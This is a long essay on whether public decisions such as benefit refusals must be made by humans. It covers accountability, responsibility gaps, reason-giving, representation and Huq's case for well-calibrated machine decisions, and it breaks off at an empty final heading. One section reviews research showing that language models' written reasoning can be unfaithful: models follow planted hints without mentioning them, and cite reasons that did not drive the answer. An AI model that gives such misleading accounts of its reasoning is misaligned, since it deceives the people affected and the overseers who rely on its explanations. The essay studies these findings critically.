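Even if computers cannot answer for decisions, it does not follow that a human must take any particular one. The argument that humans must take some decisions began with work on how systems gain authority nobody meant to give them. In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) proposed tracking each system on three scales: how much authority it has over decisions, how independently it operates, and how responsibility for its results is distributed. A credit-scoring tool that starts as decision support can gain authority without any change to its software, because staff stop disagreeing with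 it. The safeguards designed for an advisory tool are then too weak. A month later, in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), Engin and Hand argued that some functions must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it.

Engin and colleagues develop this into a test with four criteria. A decision belongs to the non-delegable core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance. For such a decision, a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", meaning that there is no decision until a person makes one. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

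Engin and colleagues add a separate test for harm that no single decision reveals. Taking down one social media post rarely threatens fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow public debate. For this kind of harm, they ask for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a human behind every removal.

Some of the four criteria justify requiring a human decision much better than others. Meeting any one of them is enough to require a human, so if "coercive power" includes small penalties, no computer could issue a parking fine. The fundamental rights criterion has a similar problem, because some questions about those rights are simple matters of fact.

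The irreversibility of a decision can justify limits on algorithms on grounds of accountability as well as risk. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can explain itself later and pay the arrears. But if an agency deports a woman to a country where she is killed, no later explanation can help her, so the person who answers for the decision must be in place before she is deported.

The criterion of contextual moral judgement best fits the accountability argument. If nobody could say in advance how to weigh a claimant's illness against her debt, the agency cannot point to an earlier human choice when she asks why it refused her claim.

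### Why a better system is harder to question

Engin and colleagues argue that greater accuracy makes it harder to establish who must answer for a decision, because as a system improves, officials come under more pressure to rely on it and have less basis for disagreeing with it. They call this the accountability-capability paradox, and they regard officials who routinely defer to a system as in effect delegating the decision. Their main example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, doesn't fit this argument well, because its debt notices were often unlawful rather than too accurate to question.

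Suppose, as before, that officials get 8% of claims wrong and the system gets 2% wrong. If each claim has two possible outcomes and the errors are independent, an official and the system will disagree on about 10% of claims, and the system will be right in 81% of those disagreements. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1%, it will be right in about 99% of them. Even a careful official who knows these figures has good reason to defer to the system almost every time they disagree.

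She is also likely to become less attentive. At an error rate of 0.1%, an official who checks 50 claims a day would see a mistake about once a month. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, a paper on the design of AI-assisted expert work, notes that checking for errors after the fact fails when systems are highly reliable, because people become complacent.

The paradox is a strong objection to relying on human review, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants humans to make the decisions themselves. An official who sees the system's recommendation before deciding is in much the same position as a reviewer. If she does not see it, she will get more claims wrong. A legislature that wants her to exercise real judgement therefore has to accept some errors that the system would have avoided.

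### Three objections to the core

Engin and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people write the rules a system follows, so its decisions are already human decisions. They reply that rules written in advance cannot settle decisions in the core, so the people who wrote the rules have not made those decisions. This reply holds for contextual moral judgement but not for the other criteria. For example, whether someone is old enough to vote concerns a fundamental right, but it depends entirely on her date of birth, and parliament decided the answer for everyone when it set the voting age.

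Another suggestion is to have a second AI system oversee the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this lengthens the chain of authorisation without bringing it to a human. They are right, because a claimant who cannot question one computer gains nothing from a second. A second system could still help a person who answers for the decision, for example by finding unusual cases, and Engin and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for purposes like this.

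They consider the strongest objection to be that well-designed systems can be more consistent than human bureaucracies, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these gains are real but point out that none of them provides someone who answers for the result. That is true, but it shows only that a system with excellent records still needs a person to answer for its decisions. That person need not have made them. An officer with a full record of how the software reached a refusal may give a tribunal a better answer than an official who refused the claim on a hunch two years ago and has forgotten it.

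### A minister who accepts responsibility

None of these replies addresses a simpler proposal. Suppose a minister tells parliament that she has authorised the system, will answer for every refusal as if it were her own, and will resign if the system goes badly wrong. Parliament can question and remove her, and the chain of authorisation reaches a human. Someone therefore answers for the system, although no official has examined a claim.

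The history that Engin and colleagues give makes this proposal hard to reject. They describe industrial-era ministers as personally responsible for every decision made under their authority. Under the Carltona principle, officials could make those decisions in the minister's name, and the minister never saw most of them. If a minister could answer for a refusal by an official in another city, it is not obvious why she could not answer for a refusal by a computer.

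One reply is that officials can understand what the person in charge wants in ways that software cannot reliably match. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human subordinates pick up unwritten purposes through professional training, unspoken knowledge of the organisation and conversation. A minister can therefore leave a good deal unsaid and still get roughly what she wanted. Because an AI agent can't be relied on to pick up purposes this way, the paper asks those who delegate to it to state their purposes in advance, in a form that they can later inspect.

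An official can also object to an instruction, refuse an unlawful one or warn a newspaper. She is a second person to question, too. A minister who does not know why a claim failed can ask the official who refused it.

Other differences favour the computer. A minister cannot be sure that 10,000 officials have read her new guidance, whereas a software change can apply to every claim from that afternoon. The differences between computers and subordinates are reasons for her to prepare more carefully before she accepts responsibility for a computer, but they do not show that she cannot accept it.

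### The debate over responsibility gaps

A deeper philosophical objection is that a minister's promise to answer for the harm done by a machine that learns might be empty. We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. If a machine behaves in ways that its makers and users can neither predict nor control, none of them seems to be responsible for the harm it does, and it makes little sense to blame the machine. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

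Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real problem is too many responsible people. Kiener begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver said the death had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

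Under Kiener's general rule, a person must answer for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and it is the central idea of Kiener's book (2025).

In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software makes a self-driving car speed up when fog briefly appears to clear, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Both people must answer for the crash, although one may have a stronger duty to do so. The same reasoning extends to testers, regulators and executives whose work contributed. But in practice nobody can question all of them, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

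Loi and Spielkamp describe a similar problem in a public office, where a recruitment officer ranks applicants with software because her managers encourage it, have trained her badly and leave her no time to do anything else. She does not know that the software is unsuitable for this job, so she can honestly say that the ranking seemed the fairest method available. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the officer's department but not from her boss or the company that built the software, and so still has no satisfactory answer even though a human, in a sense, made the decision.

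Kiener suggests that singling someone out is no longer unjust once she takes responsibility, because she has given others permission to hold her answerable. A minister does something similar when she takes office, which supports holding her answerable. Promising to take the blame is not enough to make her blameworthy, because blame normally presupposes fault, but political accountability does not depend on blame.

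The debate over responsibility gaps is about who is responsible when a machine causes harm, which is only part of what is at stake in public decisions. If a computer correctly refuses a claim, there may be no harm of the relevant kind. But if public power belongs to the citizens, the state must still answer to the claimant for the decision.

### Answering for a system and answering for a decision

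The minister chose the system, so she can justify using it by explaining that officials tested it, that it refuses fewer entitled people than they did, and that claimants can appeal. These reasons do not explain why the system refused a particular claimant.

The minister's resignation has a similar limit. If the system decides 2 million claims a year with a 2% error rate, it makes 40,000 wrong decisions, and she cannot answer for each of them by resigning. Parliament can sensibly hold her to account for the overall pattern, but each claimant needs someone with time to read their file.

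The person who answers for a rule-bound decision need not have made it. Suppose the law denies a benefit to anyone with savings above £16,000, and a claimant has £20,000. The rule and the claimant's savings are the whole reason for the refusal, and any officer with the file can give it. Parliament chose the limit and can defend it. The claimant therefore loses nothing by having a computer compare the two figures.

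Discretionary decisions are different. Suppose a learning system is used to decide whether a claimant's serious illness justifies writing off an overpayment, and the output is a refusal. The system's record might show which features contributed most to that output. Kiener distinguishes this kind of causal explanation from an answer, in which a person gives her reasons and says what good she saw in acting as she did. An official who refuses has reasons, even if they are bad ones, and the minister can find out what they were and defend or disown them. When the refusal comes from the system, nobody has judged that the claimant's illness matters less than her debt. The minister can read the file and form her own view, but she is then making that judgement for the first time, perhaps months later. So the claim that only the person who took a decision can answer for it is false for rule-bound decisions,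 but much more plausible for discretionary ones.

As a compromise, a defender of automation could let the system decide first and give anyone who asks a fresh decision from an official who can reverse it. That may be good enough for many discretionary decisions, particularly if asking is easy and the delay does little damage. It fails when the first decision has effects that a later one cannot undo. It also leaves people who never ask with a refusal that nobody had a reason for.

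## Establishing what reasons citizens are owed

If nobody had a reason for refusing a claim, the claimant might object because she wants one, even if she does not want anyone punished. Two arguments try to explain why the state owes her a reason, and neither depends on having someone to sanction. The publicity argument holds that a public decision must rest on reasons that the people it affects can find out and understand. The representation argument holds that officials act in the citizens' name and that a computer cannot.

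### Seeing that one is treated as an equal

The publicity argument draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society advances its members' interests equally and that people must be able to see that it does. On this view, a fair decision is defective if nobody can recognise it as fair. Citizens disagree about what equality requires, make mistakes, and tend to misjudge the interests of people unlike themselves, so the state's assurance alone gives a citizen little reason to believe that it treated her fairly.

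Christiano holds that a person of ordinary abilities who makes a reasonable effort should be able to confirm that the institutions treat people as equals. The state can meet this standard without revealing everything. For example, a court can hear a child's case in private.

Christiano was writing mainly about legislatures, so applying the idea to a benefits office takes a further step. The office has authority because it carries out an elected parliament's decisions. A claimant must therefore be able to connect the decision about her with the law that parliament passed, which leads to two requirements. The reason-giving requirement is that the decision rests on reasons linking the law and the facts of her case to the outcome. The accessibility requirement is that she and others with a proper interest can obtain those reasons.

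This step makes reasons seem like a way to check whether the office follows the law, and an audit might again be a better way. But the claimant learns from an audit only that the office usually treats people lawfully. Christiano's view implies that she still has a complaint, because she cannot see that the office treated her as an equal. Anyone who thinks a sound audit leaves her with no complaint will find the publicity argument much weaker.

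### One refused claim

Suppose the law grants a weekly supplement to anyone who cares for a disabled relative for at least 35 hours a week. A claimant says she looks after her father for 40 hours a week, and the office refuses her claim.

If an official made the decision, the letter might explain that the father attends a day centre on weekdays, that the claimant has at most 28 hours with him according to the centre's register and her payslips, and that the law requires 35. This reason connects the outcome to a rule and to facts about her, and she can dispute it, perhaps by showing that the centre closed for the summer.

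A rule-based system can do just as well. The program subtracts the hours at the day centre and at work, compares the remainder with 35, and prints the steps it actually took. If a programmer had mistakenly entered 45 instead of 35, the printout would show 45, and the claimant or her adviser could spot the error.

Now suppose the office uses a learning system trained on old claims. The system estimates an 81% chance that her claim is invalid, and the office refuses any claim scored above 75%. Roughly speaking, this means that investigators rejected 810 of every 1,000 past claims that resembled hers in the applicant's part-time job, postcode and late-night application.

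This refusal fails the reason-giving requirement. The law does not mention postcodes or the time of day, so these features cannot connect the law to the outcome. The score also describes other people. Of the 1,000 similar claimants, 190 were entitled to the money, and the score does not show whether she is like them.

The refusal probably fails the accessibility requirement as well. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that such systems are opaque because suppliers keep them secret, they are too complex for any one person to grasp, and the patterns they find are often unintuitive even to experts. An engineer might still be able to tell the claimant that the system would have approved her claim if she had lived two streets away. Pamuk includes such counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have reversed the result, among the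 remedies that leave people dependent on experts. The engineer's explanation would be true but would give the claimant no reason, because her street has nothing to do with how long she spends with her father.

### When a generalisation is a reason

The claim that statistical similarity is not a reason about this person is harder to defend than it looks, because officials rely on generalisations too. The official trusted the day centre's register because such registers are usually right. If one in twenty is wrong, the official's refusal also rests on a probability.

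Unlike the claimant's postcode, the register records what this particular father did. If he had stayed at home, it would probably have shown his absence, whereas her postcode would have been the same whatever she had done. The objection should therefore be to evidence that does not depend on the fact that matters in law, rather than to statistics in general. Most of this objection would not apply to a learning system that estimated her hours from the register and her payslips.

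The complaint is also weaker when the law requires a prediction. A parole board has to judge how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and nobody can do that without comparing him with other prisoners. The data may still measure something slightly different from reoffending, since they identify only the reoffenders whom the police caught. But a board member who relies on her experience of past prisoners has the same problem.

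Officials have never given reasons for some steps in a decision. A clerk who reads a handwritten date of birth cannot really explain how she recognised the 7. If a learning system reads the form instead, the claimant loses no explanation she would otherwise have had. The publicity argument counts against a learning system only where the system replaces a step that officials used to justify, or ought to have justified.

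### Who is entitled to the reasons

Lazar argues for a publicity requirement on different grounds. He holds that people may exercise power over others only within certain limits and with authorisation, and that the community must be able to tell whether they meet these conditions. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. When a constable orders a resident to pick up litter, neither of them can establish that the constable has authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

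Lazar thinks the state owes explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person whose case it decided. It need not explain every decision, provided it could do so if asked, and it can often meet its duty by explaining the system as a whole. The community would want to know which rules the system applies, what data its developers used, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its results, and who authorised the system.

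An automated office could meet this version of the requirement much more easily, but the carer would get less from it. Her fellow citizens might learn that the system uses postcodes and decide to tolerate it, but she would still not have been given a reason why she was refused.

As a compromise, an agency could use a learning system only if it publicly justified doing so and people could appeal to a tribunal that gives reasons for its decisions and does not use such a system itself. If the tribunal also relied on a learning system, the carer's appeal might produce another score instead of reasons.

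Even the stricter version of the publicity argument, which requires a reason in every case, does not require a human to make any decision, since the rule-based system in the example supplied such reasons.

### Officials who hide or invent reasons

Defenders of automation can reply that officials' stated reasons are often unreliable. The official who wrote about the day centre may have disliked the claimant's manner and looked for grounds to refuse her, perhaps without realising it. If publicity required access to the real causes of a decision, very few human decisions would meet the requirement.

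Lazar answers that officials can satisfy publicity without anyone having to read their minds. They can explain a decision by setting out the procedure they followed, the evidence they used and the rationale they gave, and others can check this against the file. This is a good defence of officials, but it also extends to algorithmic systems, which Lazar accepts could in principle meet the same standard.

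Whether the stated reason is the real one matters more for some types of decision than for others. If the carer has only 28 hours, the law requires a refusal, whatever the official felt about her. The hidden motive does harm when the official gives the money to a more charming claimant who also has only 28 hours.

When a decision is discretionary, such as whether to write off a sick claimant's debt, a hidden motive can matter even in a single case. Suppose the office says it refused because the illness is not serious enough. That reason alone does not require a refusal, so if it played no part in the decision, the claimant has not been told why the office refused.

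### Whether machine-written reasons match the output

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write reasons as fluently as officials do. Given the carer's file, a model could write a courteous letter about the day centre that cites the right section of the law. The letter would appear to meet both publicity requirements, but it gives the reason for the refusal only if the father's attendance at the day centre affected the output.

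Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. One way to test this is to ask a question, ask it again with a hint that a certain answer is correct, and see whether the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models frequently did so. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also influence a model's answers with no corresponding change in its stated reasoning, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). In a benefits office, the hint might be an old note on the file calling the claimant evasive. The model could refuse her claim because of the note but cite the day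 centre in its letter.

In other tests, researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert mistakes into it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) assessed 16 leading models step by step. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on medical questions.

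The paper calls the general-purpose models' reasoning "decorative", but its results don't support so strong a conclusion. If the carer's father also failed the legal test of disability, either ground would justify the refusal. Removing one would then change nothing, even though both could be genuine reasons. The main comparison also used film-review-style sentiment judgements and school mathematics, which are very different from benefits law.

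Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. The paper also cites evidence of unfaithful reasoning in natural settings, without planted hints, and evidence that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the text it shows to users. An agency that keeps only the final letter may therefore be discarding the more faithful record of the model's reasoning.

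*Legibility is Not Interpretability* adds that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This suggests that stated reasons will be least reliable in easy cases. That matters less if those cases are also bound by rules, because anyone can check the stated reason against the law and the file.

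An agency could also test the reasons before it relies on them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor a model's explanation gave as decisive. For the carer, the office would alter the file so that her father no longer attends the day centre, then run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the day centre was probably not decisive. The office could then restore the file and change only her postcode, which should make no difference. An official can't be tested this way because she would remember the case, which helps explain why some people think algorithms are easier to inspect than people.

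On the present evidence, an agency should not adopt the reasons in a model's letter as its own without this kind of testing. But the evidence does not show that machine-written reasons are inevitably false, and the same paper proposes using such tests to train models to give more faithful reasons. Even perfectly faithful reasons would not be enough, because they could still be legally unacceptable. If a model's letter accurately stated that the carer was refused because of her postcode, she would know why, but the law would not recognise her postcode as a reason.

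### Acting in the citizens' name

The representation argument is more ambitious, because it is about who decides as well as what reasons they give. Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *Reclaiming the Public* that public institutions speak and act in citizens' name, not just for their benefit. A neighbour who quietly pays a family's rent acts for their benefit, whereas a lawyer who settles a client's case acts in her name, so the settlement is the client's own. They think public officials' decisions belong to citizens in a similar way, and citizens can be responsible for them, so long as the decisions are consistent with the citizens' perspectives. The carer's refusal would in this sense be partly her own decision, even though she dislikes it.

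In the chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel argue that decisions by AI algorithms cannot be decisions in the public's name. Extensive use of AI distances the public from what its institutions decide and so undermines its authorship of those decisions. Good results do not make up for this, because the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how. The chapter requires that a public decision be transparent and that citizens be able to participate in it and challenge it. Algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, and Dorfman and Harel regard the failure as structural rather than temporary.

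Dorfman and Harel derive limits on privatisation from the same theory. They argue that criminal punishment, including prison, expresses the political community's condemnation of a crime, which a company cannot express on its behalf. Prison staff also constantly make choices that no contract settles, such as when to search a cell. Public prison officers make such choices too, but elected politicians can guide their institution at any time. The argument is meant to hold even if prisoners fare equally well in public and private prisons, just as the accountability objection is meant to hold even if the machine is more accurate.

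### The Israeli private prison case

Israel's Supreme Court accepted an argument of this type in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009). By eight votes to one, it struck down a 2004 law that allowed a private company to run one prison.

Seven of the judges doubted that the risk of worse treatment was enough to overturn a statute, since nobody could be certain that the company would abuse prisoners. They held that transferring power to a profit-making company in itself violated the prisoners' right to liberty. Justice Procaccia, also in the majority, thought the law's main purpose was to improve prisoners' welfare, for example by reducing overcrowding, but held that the moral authority to imprison people depends on state bodies exercising it. Justice Levy dissented, arguing that the state had only exchanged its powers for supervisory ones and that the court should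 have waited to see how the prison worked in practice.

The judgment shows that a court can enforce a limit on who exercises public power without finding that the alternative would do more harm. It offers less support for limits on computers. Much of the majority's reasoning was about profit, particularly turning prisoners into a means for a company to make money, and that objection doesn't apply to a computer that a benefits office owns and runs. Procaccia's reasoning is more relevant, but the office, as an organ of the state, could argue that it is exercising its own authority through the computer.

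The appeal to political guidance is also open to objection, even for prisons. Public prison officers develop professional habits, and politicians may not intervene for years. If it is enough that politicians could intervene, a contract could give them the same power over a private prison. If officers must actually follow the public's wishes, some public prisons will fail the test, while a closely supervised prison run by a charity might pass. Either way, what seems to matter is how people use their discretion, rather than whether their employer is public or private.

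The same criticism applies to the argument against computers. A minister can order changes to a computerised benefits system at any time, so the objection cannot be that the system is closed to political guidance. However, a minister can be responsible for a decision that was not made in the citizens' name. If she ignores what happens in a prison, she is still responsible for it, but that does not make the staff's choices express the public's view. Her promise to answer for a computer therefore does not, by itself, defeat the representation argument.

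### What officials do together

*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Frost, 2024) describes what officials might contribute that a computer cannot. Frost's "publicness" is a quality of how an administration works, so it is broader than the publicity requirement. In Frost's account, citizens have no single, settled view of the public interest, and officials must make choices without clear instructions. They do this as a "community of practice", in which they argue with colleagues, acquire know-how that no manual contains, take direction from politicians, and report problems that may lead to new laws. This gives them a chance of following the public's divided and changing views, and makes it less likely that one official's opinion will prevail.

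Frost's example of the problem is a child protection tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. It predicts whether a child will be in foster care within two years of an investigation, and a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation. People disagree about what counts as neglect, and Frost objects that using the model in effect settles this question through proxies found in the data, when the question should be left to the public.

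Frost expects the problem to persist even if engineers overcome bias and opacity. Part of the argument doesn't support this, because Frost also says that opacity prevents officials from incorporating a model's outputs into their discussions. If staff could question a score at a case conference and get a faithful answer, that obstacle would largely disappear. The county could also hold a public debate about what the tool should predict.

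In a Dutch system for childcare benefits, officials reviewed high-risk applications without knowing why the model had flagged them. Frost also worries that such work gradually erodes officials' expertise. Like Yao's worry about lost practice, Frost's is a prediction about consequences.

The remaining claim is that some judgements should come from discussion among people who share responsibility for them. This is plausible for child neglect, but less so for a benefits officer who decides 50 claims a day alone. Frost concedes that real administrations often fall short and says that the argument concerns their potential. A claimant may still reasonably ask why she should prefer the potential for discussion to a system that gives her a reason.

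### Whether the representation argument assumes its conclusion

If acting in the citizens' name simply means that a human official acts, then by definition a computer cannot do it, but this gives a doubter no reason to agree. Dorfman and Harel avoid this problem by setting conditions for acting in the citizens' name, but a computer might meet them. Suppose citizens debated a system's rules before parliament adopted them, anyone can find out how the system reached a result, and a tribunal can overturn that result. The system seems to be open to participation, transparent and open to challenge. Algorithms often fail these conditions, but that does not show that they always must.

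Lazar's version does not assume that only humans can decide. A person who lives by her horoscope and happens to prosper is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons she understands. Similarly, a community governs itself less fully if its officials rely on a system that nobody understands. Opacity is therefore a problem for the whole community as well as for the carer. The objection no longer applies once people can learn the system's reasons and endorse or reject them.

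If the representation argument is to apply even to transparent systems, it needs another reason why a computer cannot represent citizens. The best candidate is that a representative has to set aside her own preferences, ask what the people she represents could accept, and decide on that basis. Current benefits systems do not do this. The reason is not circular, since it also counts against an official who tosses a coin and would no longer apply to a machine that could genuinely deliberate on others' behalf. Whether any machine could do so is disputed, so a legislature that uses this argument relies on a contested view of what machines are. The argument also covers only decisions that the law leaves open, since parliament has already made the others on citizens' behalf.

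If engineers solved opacity, the publicity argument would still rule out refusals based on postcodes, whether a person or a system made them, but it would not require a human to decide. Only the representation argument would still require that, for open-ended decisions and on a more doubtful premise. The human would also have to consider what citizens could accept, because an official who approves a system's output without doing so is not representing them either. Perl, in *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, likewise considers the usual emphasis on keeping a human in the loop inadequate for protecting fundamental rights, and proposes an adapted form of due process.

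## Weighing the case for better decisions over human ones

A claimant who is refused money she is entitled to has a complaint against the state, whoever refused her. If an official turned her down and an automated system would have paid her, she could reasonably say that the state owed her a correct decision rather than a human one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) defends this view most thoroughly.

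Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that a right to a human decision must mean human judgement after a system has classified a particular person, because people already choose the aims, data and features of every learning system. Huq considers this right for decisions that governments make in large numbers and where systems have plenty of past cases to learn from, such as welfare claims and bail, and rejects four possible grounds for it.

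### Accuracy, dignity and mercy

Accuracy is one possible ground for limiting algorithmic decisions. American courts ask whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all its cases, and do not promise anyone a correct decision. Huq argues that where either people or a machine-learning system could do the job, the system will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives. Its mistakes may still fall mostly on one group. Huq takes this seriously but doubts that a human decision would solve the problem, because less accurate officials can make more errors and spread them just as unevenly.

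A second ground is the interest of the person affected. She may want to take part in the decision even if nothing she says will change it. Huq finds little support for this in American law, where a defendant's right to counsel mostly protects her choice of who speaks for her. A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee respect either. An official may rank her in a few minutes, hear about her failings and take a dislike to her, and an impersonal system might spare her that. Huq suspects that simply wanting to deal with a person is "little more than an aesthetic preference". She may also hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

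Huq is right that human contact can be humiliating, but the argument for an answerable human concerns accountability for the decision, not how the encounter feels. A rude official who has to defend her refusal to a tribunal provides that accountability better than a courteous chatbot does.

### Whether a human appeal removes errors

A claimant may also want a human because she has something to tell them. In an example Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

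Huq replies that we should consider everyone who would use such an appeal, not only people like Catherine Taylor. Suppose the system with the 2% error rate decides 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are valid, and makes 100 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments. It has refused 2,000 people, 1,900 of them correctly. Half of those wrongly refused and half of those correctly refused appeal to officials, who get 8% of appeals wrong. The officials correct 46 of the 50 wrongful refusals they review, but they also pay 76 people who aren't entitled to payment, so total errors rise from 200 to 230.

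The same figures also offer a defense of the appeal, because wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 54. A government might accept the extra errors if it thinks leaving a family without money is much worse than overpaying one. The result also depends on who appeals. If 90% of the people wrongly refused appeal but only 10% of the others do, total errors fall to about 132. Huq expects appeals to be less well targeted than that, because wealth and education influence who appeals, and officials cannot easily tell an honest appellant from a dishonest one.

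Huq also cites evidence that human discretion makes simple scoring schemes worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work like a basic algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. In other studies, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall.

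One of Huq's own examples suggests that human review can reduce errors. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay Huq wrote for a general audience in Psyche, discusses MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. About 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the algorithm made alone between 2013 and 2015 were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44% were false. That is far better than the algorithm alone, though Huq observes that it is not much better than flipping a coin. The officials may have had easier cases, but whether human review adds errors still seems to depend a good deal on how accurate the machine is.

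Huq has two further objections to individual appeals. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, a claimant's unexpected facts are irrelevant. And if a system lacks data it needs, the agency should add the data for everyone, since correcting a few cases by hand may only delay the repair.

### Reasons and individual treatment

The third ground is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. In Huq's view, a machine's decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied earlier when they chose the system's goal and data.

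This works well for a simple formula but less well for the carer whose postcode counted against her. Better predictions may have been a good reason to include postcodes, but they are not a reason to refuse her.

On individual treatment, Huq recognises the difference between evidence like the day centre's register, which depends on what happened, and evidence like a postcode, which does not. Huq accepts that this difference matters for deterrence, because people have less reason to obey the law if the state penalises them on probability alone. But deterrence is the state's interest, so Huq does not see why an individual should be able to complain when deterrence is missing.

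That conclusion seems hasty. Even if the carer had met every condition in the statute, the system would still have counted her postcode against her. She can complain of this on her own behalf, whether or not anyone wants to deter anything. Huq is more convincing in saying that machines can use individual evidence and that officials often rely on generalisations.

The last ground is the wider effect of machine decisions. Requiring a human decision slows the state down, which could be valuable if, for example, automated drones made killing easier. Human decisions may also help the law to develop and keep people from trusting machines too much. Huq accepts that these are reasons to design institutions carefully, but doubts that scattered individuals would achieve much by insisting on a human decision.

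### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. The article leaves the details of those last three requirements to later work. Huq's use of "well-calibrated" is broader than that of forecasters, who apply the term to a system if, for example, 80% of the claims it scores at 80% risk turn out to be invalid.

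In the Psyche essay, Huq prefers to enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. The reviewer would look at how many errors the system makes and whom they harm, and the designer would have to justify its choices against the best available technology. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, with the designer as actor and the ombudsman as forum, but the designer would answer for the system and not for any particular refusal.

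Huq argues that a mistake does not by itself show that the state wronged anyone. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, so we already tolerate some wrongful convictions. But an innocent person convicted after a fair trial can still appeal, and nobody would dismiss her complaint just because the court's error rate is low.

Huq makes two concessions that bring his position closer to the accountability objection than it first appears. One is that machines are unsuitable, now and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with an ethical or other normative element. Many discretionary decisions have such an element, and the case for an answerable human is strongest for them. But Huq's reason is technical, so like Weizenbaum's, it could stop applying as machines improve.

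Huq makes the other concession in a footnote about the claim that the state's moral legitimacy depends on people's personal participation in legal processes. Huq does not find this claim compelling but admits to having no complete answer, because the article offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. The accountability objection also concerns the state's authority, and none of Huq's four grounds fully covers it.

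### Changing preferences and other ways to protect people

Cary Coglianese, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that if machines turn out to work better, this is at least a prima facie case against a right to lower-quality human decisions. He expects public preferences to shift and thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. Some claimants now wait years for a ruling, while eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool. Customers who have used the tool are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

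The prediction may well be right, but eBay is weak evidence for it, because eBay's customers can trade elsewhere and the company does not act in their name.

*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) is equally critical of the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. Adams-Prassl does not conclude that better machines are enough, but proposes that the law should protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, whether or not they are also inside it. For instance, a benefits office might consult claimants before it buys a system, let them contest the results, and answer to a regulator that could suspend the system.

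The question has become practical in Britain, which dropped the general right to a human decision in early 2026. In an interview for Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that a human in the loop often fails to protect people from bias or error, and asks how the law can create real points of "agency, contestation and accountability". Adams-Prassl therefore shares the aim of the accountability objection but disagrees about where humans should be involved.

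Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, makes the boldest version of the opposing case by applying it to government as a whole. He imagines an AI that works out policies better than people can, and concludes that objections about legitimacy and accountability do not rule out such a system if humans choose society's fundamental goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup. That condition is harder to meet when two goals conflict and so do not determine what to do, as when a dying woman owes the state money.

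### Rerunning a decision

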